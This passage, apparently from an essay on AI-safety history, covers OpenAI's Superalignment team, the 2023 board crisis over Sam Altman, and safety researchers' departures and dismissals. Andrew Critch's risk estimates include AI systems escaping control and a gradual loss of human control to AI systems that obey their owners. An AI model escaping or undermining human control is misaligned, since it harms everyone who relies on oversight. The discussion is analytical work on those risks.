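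By July 2026, support for being able to slow AI development had spread much further inside the labs. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build the tools to do so if it became necessary. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet, so their request was weaker than FLI's in 2023, which had asked people at the labs to stop.

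MIRI drew a more drastic conclusion and made public communication and policy change its top priority, ahead of research. It explained in its April 2024 newsletter that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024). By then, MIRI publicly held the critics' position, which it had not argued in 2015, though it still supported some technical research.

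### Critch's position

Andrew Critch signed the pause letter early and promoted it, yet he wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had made the world safer on balance. He thought that releasing useful but obviously fallible products had let the public discuss AI concretely and begin to take the risk seriously. He also liked the company's Charter because it gave employees and the public something to hold OpenAI to.

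He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 per cent, and below 10 per cent without a major international effort to regulate AI. He thought a single AI escaping control was less likely, at 15 to 25 per cent, than a slower disaster, at about 50 per cent, in which many AI systems each obey their owners while people gradually lose control of the world economy. A lab could not prevent this slower disaster by solving alignment, but public understanding and regulation might, which helps explain why he valued what OpenAI had done for public debate.

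Critch also thought that critics were attacking OpenAI too much because it was the easiest target, having released more products and published more about its intentions than other labs. He thought other companies would learn to say less if openness brought only attacks. He was much harsher about Microsoft. He wanted regulators to ban it from training large models, and he hoped that more responsible investors would buy out its stake in OpenAI.

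One reader found this division of blame hard to accept, since Microsoft could release a careless chatbot only because OpenAI had decided to work with it. The reader who thought OpenAI had done more harm than good by hastening ChatGPT still credited it for its Charter, for publishing its plans and for keeping GPT-4's technical details secret. This reader guessed that OpenAI was better than about 90 per cent of the companies that might have taken its place, but gave it no credit for releasing ChatGPT, since almost any company with an impressive product would have done the same.

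That last point weakens Critch's case if the public would soon have met a similar chatbot anyway, but it doesn't affect his argument about criticism, which concerns labs' future behavior. MIRI similarly praised OpenAI's decision to publish a plan in order to reward openness, without endorsing the plan.

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI far more capable than people. Sutskever and Leike led the team, which included the existing alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. Its central aim, taken from the August 2022 plan, was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

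In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. This answered a common complaint that safety teams lacked the computing power to study the largest models. But the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 500 four years later, the promised 20 units would be only 4 per cent of the total. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had, so nobody outside the company could check whether the team was getting its share. The promise also depended on managers who could change their minds, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board tried and failed to replace in November 2023.

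### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that this made it harder for them to do their job. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

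The board had the formal powers safety advocates would have wanted, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed sides and signed it. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and Toner and McCauley had left the board.

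The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's board had less power than its employees and Microsoft. A board can credibly threaten to fire a chief executive only if the company can survive without him, and OpenAI depended on employees who could leave and on Microsoft's computers to run its models. Any later board that wanted to stop a dangerous project against Altman's wishes would be in the same position. The employees' letter doesn't show that they had examined the board's reasons and found them wrong, because many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk.

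The board crisis is much weaker evidence about what happens when directors and managers disagree over safety, because the directors didn't give safety as their reason. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later investigated the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new board commissioned that investigation, but its conclusion fits what the old board had announced.

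Testimony in Musk's lawsuit also supports the board's stated reason for firing Altman. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, the Associated Press reports that several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The judge had made clear that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, so the witnesses had little occasion to discuss safety at length, and their testimony doesn't show whether the board had other reasons.

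The dismissal was still partly connected to safety. Weeks earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. In 2024 she said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, whatever they think about the risk. But any company's board might dismiss an executive for misleading it, and these directors might have won if they had explained their decision and lined up a successor whom the staff would accept. A better test would be for a board to order a lab to delay a dangerous model, publish its reasons and see whether the managers obeyed.

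In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after creating it, moving the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the computing power it was promised. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, but denied that it was punishing them for raising safety concerns. The three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside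 organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.
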